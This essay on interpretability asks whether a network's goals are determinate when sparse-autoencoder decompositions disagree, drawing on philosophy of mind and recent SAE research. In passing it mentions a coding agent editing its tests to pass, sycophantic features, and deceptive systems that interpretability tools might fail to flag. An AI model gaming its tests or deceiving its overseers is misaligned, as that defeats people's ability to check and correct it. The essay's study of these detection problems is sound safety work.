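# Is there a fact of the matter about an AI system's goals when internal decompositions disagree?

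## What are we asking when we ask what an AI system's goals are?

Interpretability is the field that tries to explain why AI systems behave as they do, in terms people can understand. Much of the work involves splitting a trained neural network's internal activity into parts and giving them labels such as "Golden Gate Bridge", "unsafe code" and "sadness". Some researchers hope to find a system's goals in the same way. Whether there is anything definite to find depends partly on how neural networks work and partly on what it takes for anything to want or believe something, which is an old problem in the philosophy of mind.

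### What a network computes

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, joined by connections that each have a number called a weight. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by the weight on its connection, adds up the results, and applies a fixed rule, the activation function, to the sum. Suppose a neuron receives 2 and 3 along connections with weights 0.5 and −1. The sum is 1 − 3 = −2. With a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, the neuron outputs 0. A second neuron in the same layer that receives the same numbers with weights of 1 and 1 outputs 5. The list of numbers a layer produces for a given input is called its activation, so the activation of this two-neuron layer is (0, 5). The next layer takes that list as its input, and so on up to the output.

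A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) give the example of "To be or not to", after which a model might give "be" the highest probability. To write text, the system picks a likely token, appends it, and runs again on the longer sequence.

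Developers choose an architecture, a body of data and a loss function, which scores how badly the network did. An optimisation algorithm, rather than a person, then sets the weights, adjusting them a little at a time to lower the score over millions or billions of examples. A chatbot goes through several rounds of this. It first learns to predict the next token across trillions of words, then trains on sample conversations, and then on responses that people have ranked. No one writes a line of code that specifies the model's goals. A thermostat has a dial that shows the temperature it works towards. Training may produce something like that dial inside a network, but engineers didn't put it there and don't know in advance where to look for it.

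The loss function shaped the system, but it need not describe what the system now does, so we can't assume it is the system's goal. Millière and Buckner call a closely related mistake the redescription fallacy, the inference that because developers trained a model to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it does. Later rounds of training also reward things other than token prediction.

Developers can also type a goal into the prompt. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses simulated characters that Park and colleagues built from language models. One character's initial description included planning a Valentine's Day party. This goal is written in plain English, but it is an input, and what the network does with it depends on weights that nobody wrote.

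### Features and decompositions

So researchers look inside the system. Neurons are the obvious parts to start with, but there is evidence that a single neuron can respond to several unrelated properties of the input. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes the hypothesis this prompted, that a concept may correspond to a direction in the space of a layer's activations. If a layer has a thousand neurons, each of its activations is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a fixed pattern of proportions across many neurons. Directions need only be nearly perpendicular to interfere little with one another, and there are far more nearly perpendicular directions than there are neurons.

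A decomposition is a way of splitting a network's activations or computation into parts, to which researchers then assign meanings. A feature is one such part, usually a direction, that researchers take to stand for a concept. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is a second network that researchers train to rebuild the first network's activations from a few active features in a very large learned dictionary. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Chalmers (2025) describes the best-known case, a 2024 study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. By Chalmers's rough figures, the autoencoder represented an activation of some 10,000 numbers with about 100 active features out of 34 million. One feature was active for text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, Claude began to talk obsessively about the bridge. Just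 under half of the features seemed interpretable, but that result relied on Claude's own interpretations of them.

The evidence for the bridge feature is what activates it and what changes when someone amplifies it. If a goal left both kinds of evidence, a developer could look for it before the system acted on it. Williams and colleagues count this among the field's major hopes, since a deceptive system's behaviour may give no sign that anything is wrong. But Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that the methods for mapping feature directions and circuits onto beliefs, desires and intentions are too fragile for this purpose.

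Williams and colleagues reject the idea that a network has one true decomposition, which researchers often imply when they talk of carving it at its joints. Biologists explain the same animal by its organs, its cells or its molecules, and no level is the real one. Likewise, on their view, a decomposition of a network is a tool that can be good or bad for predicting, intervening or detecting deception. But facts about organs and facts about cells can all be true together. Different methods do split the same network differently, and a harder case for this view would be two equally useful splits that led researchers to ascribe incompatible goals to the network.

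### From active concepts to goals

Philosophers class beliefs and desires as propositional attitudes. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, so "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. A propositional attitude is a state of taking a stance towards a proposition. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life. Someone else might doubt or dread it, and the proposition would be the same.

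A belief is the attitude of taking a proposition to be true. A goal is a desire-like attitude: a system with the goal that P is disposed to act so as to make P true. A false belief is a mistake, but an unfulfilled desire is not. A value is also desire-like, but it is standing and general, such as wanting users to hear the truth, whereas a goal can be as specific as wanting one test to pass by noon. Chalmers also distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment from dispositional ones, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. In a network, active attitudes would show up in the activations, and dispositional ones would sit in the weights. Values are presumably mostly dispositional, so someone who looks only at the current activations could miss them.

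Chalmers distinguishes conceptual interpretability, which means finding the concepts a system uses, from propositional interpretability, which means finding its attitudes. The first falls well short of the second. Suppose the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a network. They might belong to the proposition *kill humans* or to *don't kill humans*, and a system would need both concepts even to refuse to help with a murder. Once we know the proposition, we still don't know whether the system wants it, fears it, expects it, or is only supposing it for the sake of argument.

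The 2024 study contains a subtler example, a feature that is active when Claude is being sycophantic. The feature may mark a trait of Claude's behavior rather than a goal, although a reader could easily take it for a goal. Chalmers points out that one can flatter people without having the goal of flattering them, or even the concept of flattery.

Beliefs have so far been an easier target than goals because they are easier to check. In an experiment that Chalmers reports, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello, then trained probes, simple classifiers that take activations as input, to tell from the network's activity whether there was a black tile on a given square. When researchers altered the activity so that it coded for a white tile, the network's moves changed to suit a white tile. The experimenters could do all this because they could see the board. To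 train a probe for goals the same way, they would need examples in which they already knew the network's goals, which are what the probe is supposed to find.

Chalmers's ideal for the field is a thought log, a running list of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, then a judgment, held with credence 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. Chalmers is speaking of generalised attitudes, in the undemanding sense in which a thermostat represents the room as being at 60 degrees and aims at 70. This lets us set aside the sceptics' objection that a chess program has no mind and so neither believes nor wants anything. But the entries in a log of generalised attitudes still have to be correct, and it is not obvious that there is always a correct entry.

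### Conduct, evidence and fact

A coding agent asked to make a program pass its tests might sometimes edit the tests instead. Its developer may want to know whether it will do this again on the next job. The developer might be able to find out from a long enough record of past runs, or by running the network on the new input, without referring to goals. Chalmers grants that an algorithmic account will often predict better than one in terms of attitudes. But an algorithmic account would leave out the system's reasons, and it might miss patterns that hold across many different jobs.

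Or the developer may want to know what the runs and the active features show about the agent's aim. The agent may want the tests to pass, or the user's approval, or working code that it is bad at producing. Evidence can favour one of these descriptions over the others, strongly or weakly, but only if there is a fact about the agent's aim for it to be evidence of. This raises the question of whether, given every relevant fact, exactly one of the descriptions would be true.

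Philosophers distinguish two ways we can fail to find an answer. One is underdetermination, in which the evidence does not single out one answer, though there may be one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of a shopping trip. Suppose I know only that you spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. I can rule out six oranges, but you could have bought one orange and eight apples, two and six, three and four, or four and two. I could find out which by looking in the bag.

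A question is indeterminate when it has no single answer, even given all the facts. One example is whether a man who is 1.8 metres tall counts as tall. Measuring him more accurately would not settle the question, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes in its discussion of vagueness that no amount of investigation or analysis of the concept would either.

It is easy to confuse a lack of decisive evidence with the lack of a fact, and W. V. O. Quine accused Noam Chomsky of doing so. Quine held that nothing objective decides between certain rival translations of an unknown language. Chomsky replied that rival theories can fit the same data in any science, yet nobody concludes that there are no facts about tables and trees. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine answered that if we accepted one complete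 theory of nature and incompatible translations still fit everything in it, there would be no further fact for one of them to get right. This gives a test for indeterminacy but does not show that anything passes it. Quine himself came to call the stronger form of his thesis, on which equally correct translations can differ in the meaning they give whole sentences, a conjecture.

Networks suit the test better than people do. David Lewis imagined an interpreter who has all the physical facts about a man named Karl and must work out Karl's beliefs and desires from them, and Lewis admitted that this was no real-life task. It nearly is one for a network, because developers have the weights, can record the activations, and can rerun the system under altered conditions as often as they like. When two accounts of a network's goals both fit all this evidence, it is harder to attribute the disagreement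 to a missing measurement. Relevant facts may still be missing, though, because on many theories what a state is about also depends on the system's surroundings or its training history.

The answer can also differ from one goal to another. Quine thought that most ascriptions of belief have a fact behind them, in the believer's nervous system, but that some do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine* quotes the example of belief in the essential nobility of man, which may be hard to tell from lip service. Similarly, there could be a fact that a chess program aims to win, but no fact about whether it also values elegant play. Some disagreements between decompositions are only about names. Respelling a term throughout a theory strictly produces a different set of sentences, but Quine attached no importance to that difference. Two decompositions that list the same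 features under different names differ only in this way.

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), a conference abstract, applies the worry to thought logging. If a system's attitudes are whichever ones make best sense of its behaviour and internal organisation, several incompatible sets may do equally well, and the log will then depend on choices the interpreter made beforehand. The abstract calls this "underdetermined", but it concludes that there may be no unique sequence of beliefs and desires to recover, which is indeterminacy. That conclusion depends on this view of attitudes, so the abstract leaves open rejecting the view or defending constraints strict enough to pick out a single interpretation.

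Three views about what a goal is matter most here. On Daniel Dennett's intentional-stance view, a system has a goal if treating it as a rational agent with that goal and suitable beliefs predicts its behaviour well. Functionalists hold that a goal is any state that has the right causal relations to inputs, other states and behaviour. Representationalists hold that a system has a goal only if some inner state represents the goal and helps cause the system's behaviour.

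These views can lead to different conclusions when two incompatible interpretations fit a system's behavior equally well. Functionalism is compatible with both Dennett's approach and the representationalist's, so it does not settle the question by itself. Dennett and Donald Davidson accepted that incompatible interpretations can be equally good, and that in such cases there may be no fact about which is correct. A representationalist can reply that the interpretations are equally good only when judged from the outside, and that examining the network's internals would show which is correct. This is a good reply as long as the people examining the internals agree about what they contain.

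## How can one network have several correct decompositions?

A list of numbers can be written as a sum in many ways. The list (5, 3) is (5, 0) plus (0, 3), but it is also (4, 4) plus (1, −1). When researchers decompose an activation into features, they pick one such sum, and nothing in the activation makes one sum more correct than another. So they add a requirement, usually that the sum should have few terms. Under some conditions this leaves a single answer, but a real network's activations may not meet those conditions.

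### Rebuilding an activation from a few features

Let x be an activation with n numbers. A dictionary D is a set of K feature directions, d₁ to d_K, each a unit vector of n numbers. A code z is a list of K coefficients, one per feature, and Dz means the sum z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_Kd_K. The aim is x ≈ Dz with nearly all the coefficients at zero. K is usually much larger than n. A code is m-sparse if at most m of its coefficients are nonzero.

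Sparse dictionary learning is the search for a dictionary and codes that do this well over a large body of inputs. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, gives a standard objective. Apart from a constant, it is to minimise the average over inputs of

‖x − (Dz + b)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

with no coefficient below zero. The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The bias b is an offset that stays the same for every input. ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the coefficients, and λ sets how heavily that sum counts against a solution. The directions must have length 1 because otherwise one could double every direction, halve every coefficient, and cut the penalty without changing anything of substance. Another version puts a cap of m on the number of active features instead of charging for them. Wang, Quach and colleagues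 (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, point out that the capped problem is NP-hard, so nobody has an efficient method that solves it in every case.

Classical methods run a new search for each input's code. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) adds an encoder, which computes the code with a formula such as z = ReLU(Wx + c), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training determines W and c along with the dictionary. The formula takes little enough compute to run on billions of tokens, but it limits which codes an SAE can produce. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) argue in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that such a simple formula may miss the best code even when the dictionary is right.

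### Three dictionaries for the same activations

Suppose a chatbot has a layer of two neurons, whose activation is (2, 2) on half of its inputs and (2, 0) on the other half. Researchers read the first number as "the user would approve" and the second as "the statement is accurate". The next layer adds the two numbers to get a score for making the statement. A statement the user would approve of therefore scores 4 if it is accurate and 2 if it isn't. The developer wants to know whether the chatbot would tell the truth just as readily if approval were not a factor.

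Here are three dictionaries for this layer, with the bias set to zero. The √2s only keep the directions at length 1.

| Dictionary | Features | (2, 2) equals | (2, 0) equals | Average number of active features | Average sum of coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1) | 2a₁ + 2a₂ | 2a₁ | 1.5 | 3 |
| B | b₁ = (1, 1)/√2, b₂ = (1, −1)/√2 | 2√2 b₁ | √2 b₁ + √2 b₂ | 1.5 | 2.83 |
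| C | c₁ = (1, 0), c₂ = (1, 1)/√2 | 2√2 c₂ | 2c₁ | 1 | 2.41 |

All three decompositions rebuild both activations exactly. In A, the features are approval and accuracy. B has no approval feature. Its b₁ is active on every input but twice as strongly for true statements, so a researcher might call it "good thing to say". Its b₂ is active only for false statements that the user would like. In C, c₁ points in the approval direction but is active only when the statement is false, and c₂ is active only when the statement is true.

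To answer the developer's question of whether the chatbot would act the same without approval, a researcher might take a welcome truth, delete the approval feature, and measure the score. With dictionary A, this removes 2a₁ from (2, 2), which leaves (0, 2) and a score of 2. With B, the nearest thing to an approval feature is b₁, the only active feature, and deleting it leaves (0, 0) and a score of 0. With C, the approval feature is already inactive on this input, so deleting it changes nothing and the score stays at 4. Without approval, then, the chatbot would act half as strongly under A, not at all under B, and exactly the same under C.

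On a welcome falsehood, deleting the approval feature reduces the score to 0 under both A and C. So someone who used A might conclude that the chatbot gives approval and accuracy equal weight, while someone who used C might conclude that it tells the truth for its own sake and flatters only when it has no truth to tell. A developer would care about conclusions like these, and both come from the same network of two neurons and one addition.

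The network's score for any given activation is the same under all three dictionaries. An activation of (0, 2) produces a score of 2, (0, 0) produces 0 and (2, 2) produces 4. The dictionaries differ in which of these activations counts as the same situation with the approval removed.

Each dictionary also has an advantage. A matches the network's own neurons. B isolates b₁, the only direction that affects the score. C is the sparsest. To choose among them, a researcher needs a reason to think that one of these advantages indicates which parts the network really has.

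The researcher could make C agree with A by removing everything in (2, 2) that lies along the direction (1, 0), instead of deleting the feature c₁. This leaves (0, 2). But c₂ lies partly along (1, 0), and the change assumes that this part of c₂ is approval, which only someone who already accepts A's decomposition would grant. If c₂ is how the network encodes a true statement, removing that part damages the accuracy feature as well.

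*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, recommends treating the features an SAE finds as one valid approximate decomposition, not as the true features. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello are stricter about explanations of how a network works. They say that if two SAEs yield different candidate mechanisms, the mechanisms cannot both be right. Both positions can be true here. A, B and C are all correct as ways to rebuild the activations, but they conflict as accounts of what approval contributes to the score, and the second use is the one that matters for finding goals.

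### Harmless differences and rival ones

Two dictionaries can differ without disagreeing. For example, one might list a₂ before a₁. In versions of the method that permit it, one might also double a direction's length and halve its coefficient, or reverse a direction and make its coefficient negative. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) therefore treats two decompositions as the same if reordering and rescaling can turn one into the other.

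These changes can reasonably be called harmless because they don't alter what a feature contributes to an activation, which is its coefficient times its direction. For example, 2 × (1, 0) and 1 × (2, 0) are the same contribution. Deleting the feature removes the same numbers in both cases, so every deletion experiment gives the same result. A rival decomposition changes the contributions themselves. B is a rival of A because no relabelling of b₁ and b₂ gives a part of the activation that equals (2, 0) on a welcome truth.

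It can be hard to say whether two rival decompositions share a feature. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) compare features by their directions, by the inputs that activate them, and by how removing them changes the output. They prove that the first two comparisons can completely disagree. Even with exact reconstruction, two features can have the same direction and never be active together, or have perpendicular directions and always be active together in the same proportions.

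The example contains milder cases. The approval features of A and C have a similarity of 1 by direction but only 0.71 by activation, because c₁ is inactive on half of the inputs that activate a₁. The activation patterns of A's accuracy feature and c₂ match perfectly, but their directions have a similarity of 0.71. A researcher who matched features by direction would report that A and C agree about approval, and would miss the disagreement that determines the answer to the developer's question.

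### When sparsity leaves only one answer

Mathematicians have known for some time that sparsity can single out one decomposition. The condition uses a quantity called the spark of a dictionary, which is the smallest number of its features that are linearly dependent, meaning that some combination of them with non-zero coefficients cancels to zero. If codes are m-sparse, the condition is

spark(D) > 2m.

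Suppose two m-sparse codes, z and z′, rebuild the same activation, so that Dz = Dz′. Then D(z − z′) = 0. The difference z − z′ involves at most 2m features, so if the codes differ, some combination of 2m or fewer features, with nonzero weights, sums to zero. If the spark is greater than 2m, no such combination exists, and each activation has at most one m-sparse code.

Combining the features of A and C gives a dictionary that fails the test. It has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, and its spark is 3 because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. That is enough for codes with one active feature, but codes with two need a spark of at least 5. With two features allowed, (2, 2) can be either approval plus accuracy or the combined feature alone. So researchers could agree on the dictionary and still disagree about which features are active on a given input. Nelson,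 Karaletsos and Locatello prove more generally that, for some dictionaries, any encoder that uses all the features has an alternative that reconstructs equally well but activates different features on some inputs.

The spark condition makes the code unique once the dictionary is known. The dictionary itself is unique only if the inputs are also varied enough. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved that if a dictionary meets the spark condition and the data include enough samples of every combination of m features, any other dictionary of the same size that rebuilds the data with m-sparse codes can differ only in the order and scaling of its features. When each input has one active feature, one sample per feature is enough.

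C satisfies this one-feature version of the theorem. If we require one active feature per input, C is the only two-feature dictionary that works. But the theorem assumes that a sparse dictionary generated the data, and shows that this dictionary can be recovered. It doesn't establish that this network's activity was built from single features. If approval and accuracy are two separate features that often occur together, the premise is false, but the method still returns C.

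In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove a stronger uniqueness result that also covers dictionaries of different sizes. If a dictionary reconstructs every activation exactly, no other exact dictionary can have a lower maximum number of features active at once, and any exact dictionary with fewer features in total must use at least twice that maximum on some input. The proof relies on the strong assumption that every combination of features, up to the maximum number, occurs in a rich variety of proportions. They note that the strength of the conclusion could be taken as evidence against the idea that networks have such features at all.

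Real activations may fall short of these assumptions for several reasons, one of which is the number of possible feature combinations. Nelson and colleagues used dictionaries of 4,096 features with 40 active at a time, which allows roughly 10⁹⁶ combinations, and no body of text contains them all. The theorems give sufficient conditions for a unique decomposition, so activations that fail them may still have only one, but this is no longer guaranteed. Checking the spark of a large dictionary is also NP-hard.

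Trained SAEs also reconstruct activations imperfectly. Wang and colleagues describe a proof that an SAE with exactly sparse codes and zero error would meet the spark condition. But a standard SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on the small language model Pythia-160M had an error of about 17% of the activation's squared length, which leaves plenty of room for other decompositions. A low error doesn't show that the features are right, either. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) built artificial activations from features they had chosen, and found that an SAE could bring the error nearly to zero without recovering any of those features. They propose tying some of the SAE's features to directions that researchers already know, which helps only when such directions are available.

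The features may also cancel one another inside the network. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that stores three features in two dimensions by pointing two of them in opposite directions. When these two have strengths of 1.0 and 0.8, only the difference of 0.2 remains in the activation. The SAE then assigns them strengths of 0.2 and 0, so a third feature with a strength of 0.5 looks like the strongest. Cui and colleagues show that such losses disappear when features are so rare that almost no two are active together.

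### Features that occur only together

The most important failure for the approval example is that some features imply others. In the data, every accurate statement is also one the user would approve of. An unwelcome truth, with an activation of (0, 2), would distinguish A from B and C, because A rebuilds it with one feature, while B and C would need negative coefficients, which the objective forbids. If such inputs exist but nobody has run them yet, the data so far don't settle the choice between dictionaries, but more data could. If the network never produces such an activation, even unlimited data would not rule out any of the three.

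In fact there are infinitely many. Peng and colleagues give an identity that turns one exact dictionary into a whole family whenever one feature occurs only alongside another. Applied to dictionary A, it says that for a number t,

z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + tz₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ − ta₁).

Only approval's coefficient and accuracy's direction change. The extra ta₁ in one term cancels the missing ta₁ in the other, so their sum stays the same. On a welcome truth, the approval feature contributes (2 + 2t, 0) and the accuracy feature contributes (−2t, 2). Deleting approval leaves a score of 2 − 2t, which is 2 at t = 0 (dictionary A), 1 at t = ½ and 0 at t = 1. At t = −1, the approval coefficient is zero and the accuracy direction is (1, 1), giving dictionary C.

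Peng and colleagues regard the members of this family as equivalent in one respect, because their features are active on the same inputs. In this example, that holds for every t above −1. A researcher who named features by the inputs that activate them would give all these dictionaries the same two labels. Yet deleting the feature labelled "approval" could have almost any effect, depending on the dictionary.

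The sparsity penalty does favor one member of the family, C. With directions of length 1, the coefficients for an activation can never add up to less than the activation's own length. (2, 2) has a length of 2.83 and (2, 0) has a length of 2, so the average sum can't go below 2.41, and C reaches that minimum. If the objective instead capped the number of active features at two, A, B and C would tie. Because approval never varies in this example, an SAE with a bias could do better still by setting the bias to (2, 0) and keeping a single feature for accuracy, which would leave no approval feature to delete.

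Approval in dictionary C is an example of feature absorption. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) coined the term in *A is for Absorption* for cases where a feature seems to track a general concept but stays inactive on some inputs that fall under it, because a more specific feature has taken over its direction. They first produced it in a toy model with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only alongside another, the SAE's feature for the more general one stopped activating on inputs that contained both, and its feature for the more specific one combined both directions.

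They then found it in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. One SAE had a feature that was active on most words that start with S. It was not active on "short", though the model could spell that word, and a separate feature for "short" was active instead. The "short" feature's direction contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction, but the feature was active about five times as strongly, which made up the difference. Deleting the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from that feature, deleting the rest had no significant effect.

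This is the repair that assumed A's way of dividing things up, which is well supported here because anyone can check what letter a word starts with and train a probe on words of every kind. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested, and warn that it makes features unreliable for detecting things like deception. A "deception" feature might be inactive because there is no deception, or because a more specific feature has absorbed it.

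Dorrell shows that optimizing the objective leads to absorption. In an optimal dictionary, no feature is active only when another feature is. The dictionary therefore can't contain both a "labrador" feature and a "dog" feature that is active for all dogs. Either "dog" splits into breeds, or it becomes active only for dogs that aren't labradors. Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of features in an SAE trained on GPT-2 small and found none that broke this rule. The method would leave out a general "dog" feature whether or not the network had a general concept of a dog, so the feature's absence doesn't show that the network lacks the concept.

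Peng and colleagues are more hopeful. Their theory predicts that general features will return in large enough SAEs if researchers allow the right number of active features. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on two models that turn text into lists of numbers. In one of these models, the feature for words starting with "a" got worse as the SAEs grew, then recovered at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active features as the largest. This suggests that some absorption comes from demanding too much sparsity and can be avoided. Allowing more active features doesn't help with features that always occur together, which Peng and colleagues say no method of this kind can separate.

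All of these results about optimal dictionaries assume that training finds the optimum, and it may not. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes 200 SAEs trained on artificial data from different random starting points. None recovered all the true features or merged features in the way the theory predicts. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but few of the features in their dictionaries matched true ones.

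## How much do decompositions of real language models disagree?

A number called the seed determines an SAE's random starting weights. If a language model's activations had one best decomposition and training always found it, SAEs with different seeds would end up with the same features in a different order. To test this, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on activations from the sixth layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same eight billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the seed.

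Each feature in an SAE has encoder weights, which determine when it is active, and a direction, which it adds to the rebuilt activation. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of the two SAEs to maximize average similarity, once by encoder weights and once by direction. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. By this standard, the SAEs shared 42% of their features. Most pairs were either clearly alike or clearly unrelated, so the result probably doesn't depend much on the threshold.

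Training SAEs from more seeds reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others, and the trend suggested that some would remain unmatched however many SAEs were trained. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. On Pythia, agreement fell as the SAEs got bigger and rose with longer training. SAEs that penalise the sum of the coefficients agreed more than those that cap the number of active features. Earlier studies of small SAEs on GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of features were shared.

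Some of the unmatched features were meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model given only this description could predict quite well when the feature would be active. Its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and seemed to be about single characters inside longer words. Someone who trained only the second SAE might conclude that Pythia has no feature for these citations. Similarly, a developer who searches one SAE for a feature about deceiving users and doesn't find one might wrongly conclude that the model has none.

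Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to local optima, which are solutions that no small adjustment would improve. This explanation weakens the case for indeterminacy, since some runs may have stopped at worse decompositions than others, and a better search might make their results agree.

On the other hand, 42% may overstate how much the two SAEs agree. Dictionaries A and C for the two-neuron chatbot would count as sharing all their features, because their directions have similarities of 1 and 0.71 and their encoder weights have similarities of 0.71 and 1 when each dictionary uses its simplest encoder. Yet A and C imply different predictions about what the chatbot would do without approval.

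### Missing features and compound features

Like the seed, the number of features in an SAE is an arbitrary choice that researchers have to make. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any size gives a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (no feature has smaller features as parts).

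Leask and colleagues tested whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) was complete by adding a feature from a larger SAE trained on the same layer, a method they call stitching. If the reconstructed activations improve, the smaller SAE was missing some information. If they get worse, the smaller SAE already had that information and the added feature duplicates it. In GPT-2 small, an SAE with 1,536 features had a feature for the phrase "make sure", but the nearest features in an SAE with 768 features had similarities of only about 0.3. In total, 657 of the 1,536 features had no close match in the smaller SAE. The largest SAE they trained on this layer had 98,304 features, and reconstruction error was still falling at that size.

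Compound features are more of a problem for the idea of a single correct list than missing features are, because a list with missing features can be extended. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could use six features and activate two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE could use nine features, one for each combination, and activate only one. The nine-feature dictionary is sparser, so the training objective favours it even if the network itself represents colour and shape separately.

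Leask and colleagues looked for such compounds by training an SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the feature directions of another SAE instead of on a model's activations. It rebuilt 49,152 directions from a dictionary of 2,304, using about four dictionary entries for each. The direction for Albert Einstein split into parts related to science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct feature from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of ordinary SAEs of about the same size as the meta-SAE.

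But the meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation among the directions. The rest may include whatever makes the Einstein feature about Einstein rather than another famous German scientist. So the experiment shows that many features share parts, but not that they are only the sum of those parts. Leask and colleagues studied two models and no very large SAEs, and they remain unsure whether canonical features exist. They recommend choosing the SAE size that suits the task.

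Whether Einstein is one feature or six matters little, but the same question would matter more for a feature labelled "deceive the user". If the SAE had combined *deceive* with *user* because the two often occur together, the feature could be active whenever the model's reasoning includes deception as an option, even if the model then acts honestly.

### Random features that pass the tests

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) give reasons to distrust the scores used to choose between SAEs that disagree. They first built artificial activations from 3,200 known features and trained four types of SAE on them, each with the correct dictionary size and average number of active features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, each type accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them found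 only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all common ones. The fourth, which activates a fixed number of features on every input, found 43%, compared with 99.9% when all the features were equally common.

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real model, so researchers compared ordinary sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with deliberately restricted ones on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. In one restricted version, they set the feature directions at random and kept them fixed during training. In another, training could adjust each direction, but its similarity to its random starting point had to stay at least 0.8. In a third, they froze the encoder. If the usual scores measured whether an SAE had found the model's features, the restricted SAEs should have scored much worse.

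Some of the baselines scored nearly as well as ordinary SAEs. On interpretability, which measures how well a description of a feature predicts when it is active, the baselines scored 0.87 and the SAEs 0.90. On a test of whether single features track concepts such as sentiment or programming language, the baselines scored 0.69 and the SAEs 0.72. On a test of editing one fact without disturbing others, such as making the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French, the baselines scored 0.73 and the SAEs 0.72.

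The SAEs whose directions could move within a limited range came closest to ordinary SAEs on reconstruction and editing. That range was fairly wide. A random direction in 2,304 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any particular target, but it could move far enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 to that target. The SAEs with fully random directions were clearly worse at reconstruction and scored about 0.6 on the editing test. They tracked concepts as well as ordinary SAEs did, presumably because some of their 73,728 random directions will line up with almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests and do not conclude that SAEs are useless. Still, finding a feature that is active on deceptive text and has a sensible description is weak evidence that the model uses that feature.

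Another weakness of average scores is that they give every feature the same weight. Zhang and Wang (2026) evaluated hundreds of SAEs in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* and report that the features that contribute most to the activations tend to be harder to interpret and are more often near-duplicates of one another. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active features supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and in some SAEs they supplied more than 30%. An SAE can therefore have a high average score even when the features that contribute most to the activations are hard to interpret.

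### Attempts to make features stable

If the problem is how researchers train SAEs, better training should reduce it. Nelson and colleagues changed the standard design in three ways. They allowed negative coefficients, so that an SAE would not need separate features for opposite directions. They penalized features that are active together and point in similar directions. They also replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines its output over five steps. They then trained each version with several seeds and measured the overlap between SAEs, which is the number of features both activate on an input divided by the number that either activates.

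| Changes to the standard SAE | Overlap on artificial data | Overlap on Pythia-160M | Error on Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Negative coefficients | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Negative coefficients and penalty | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| All three | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.15 |

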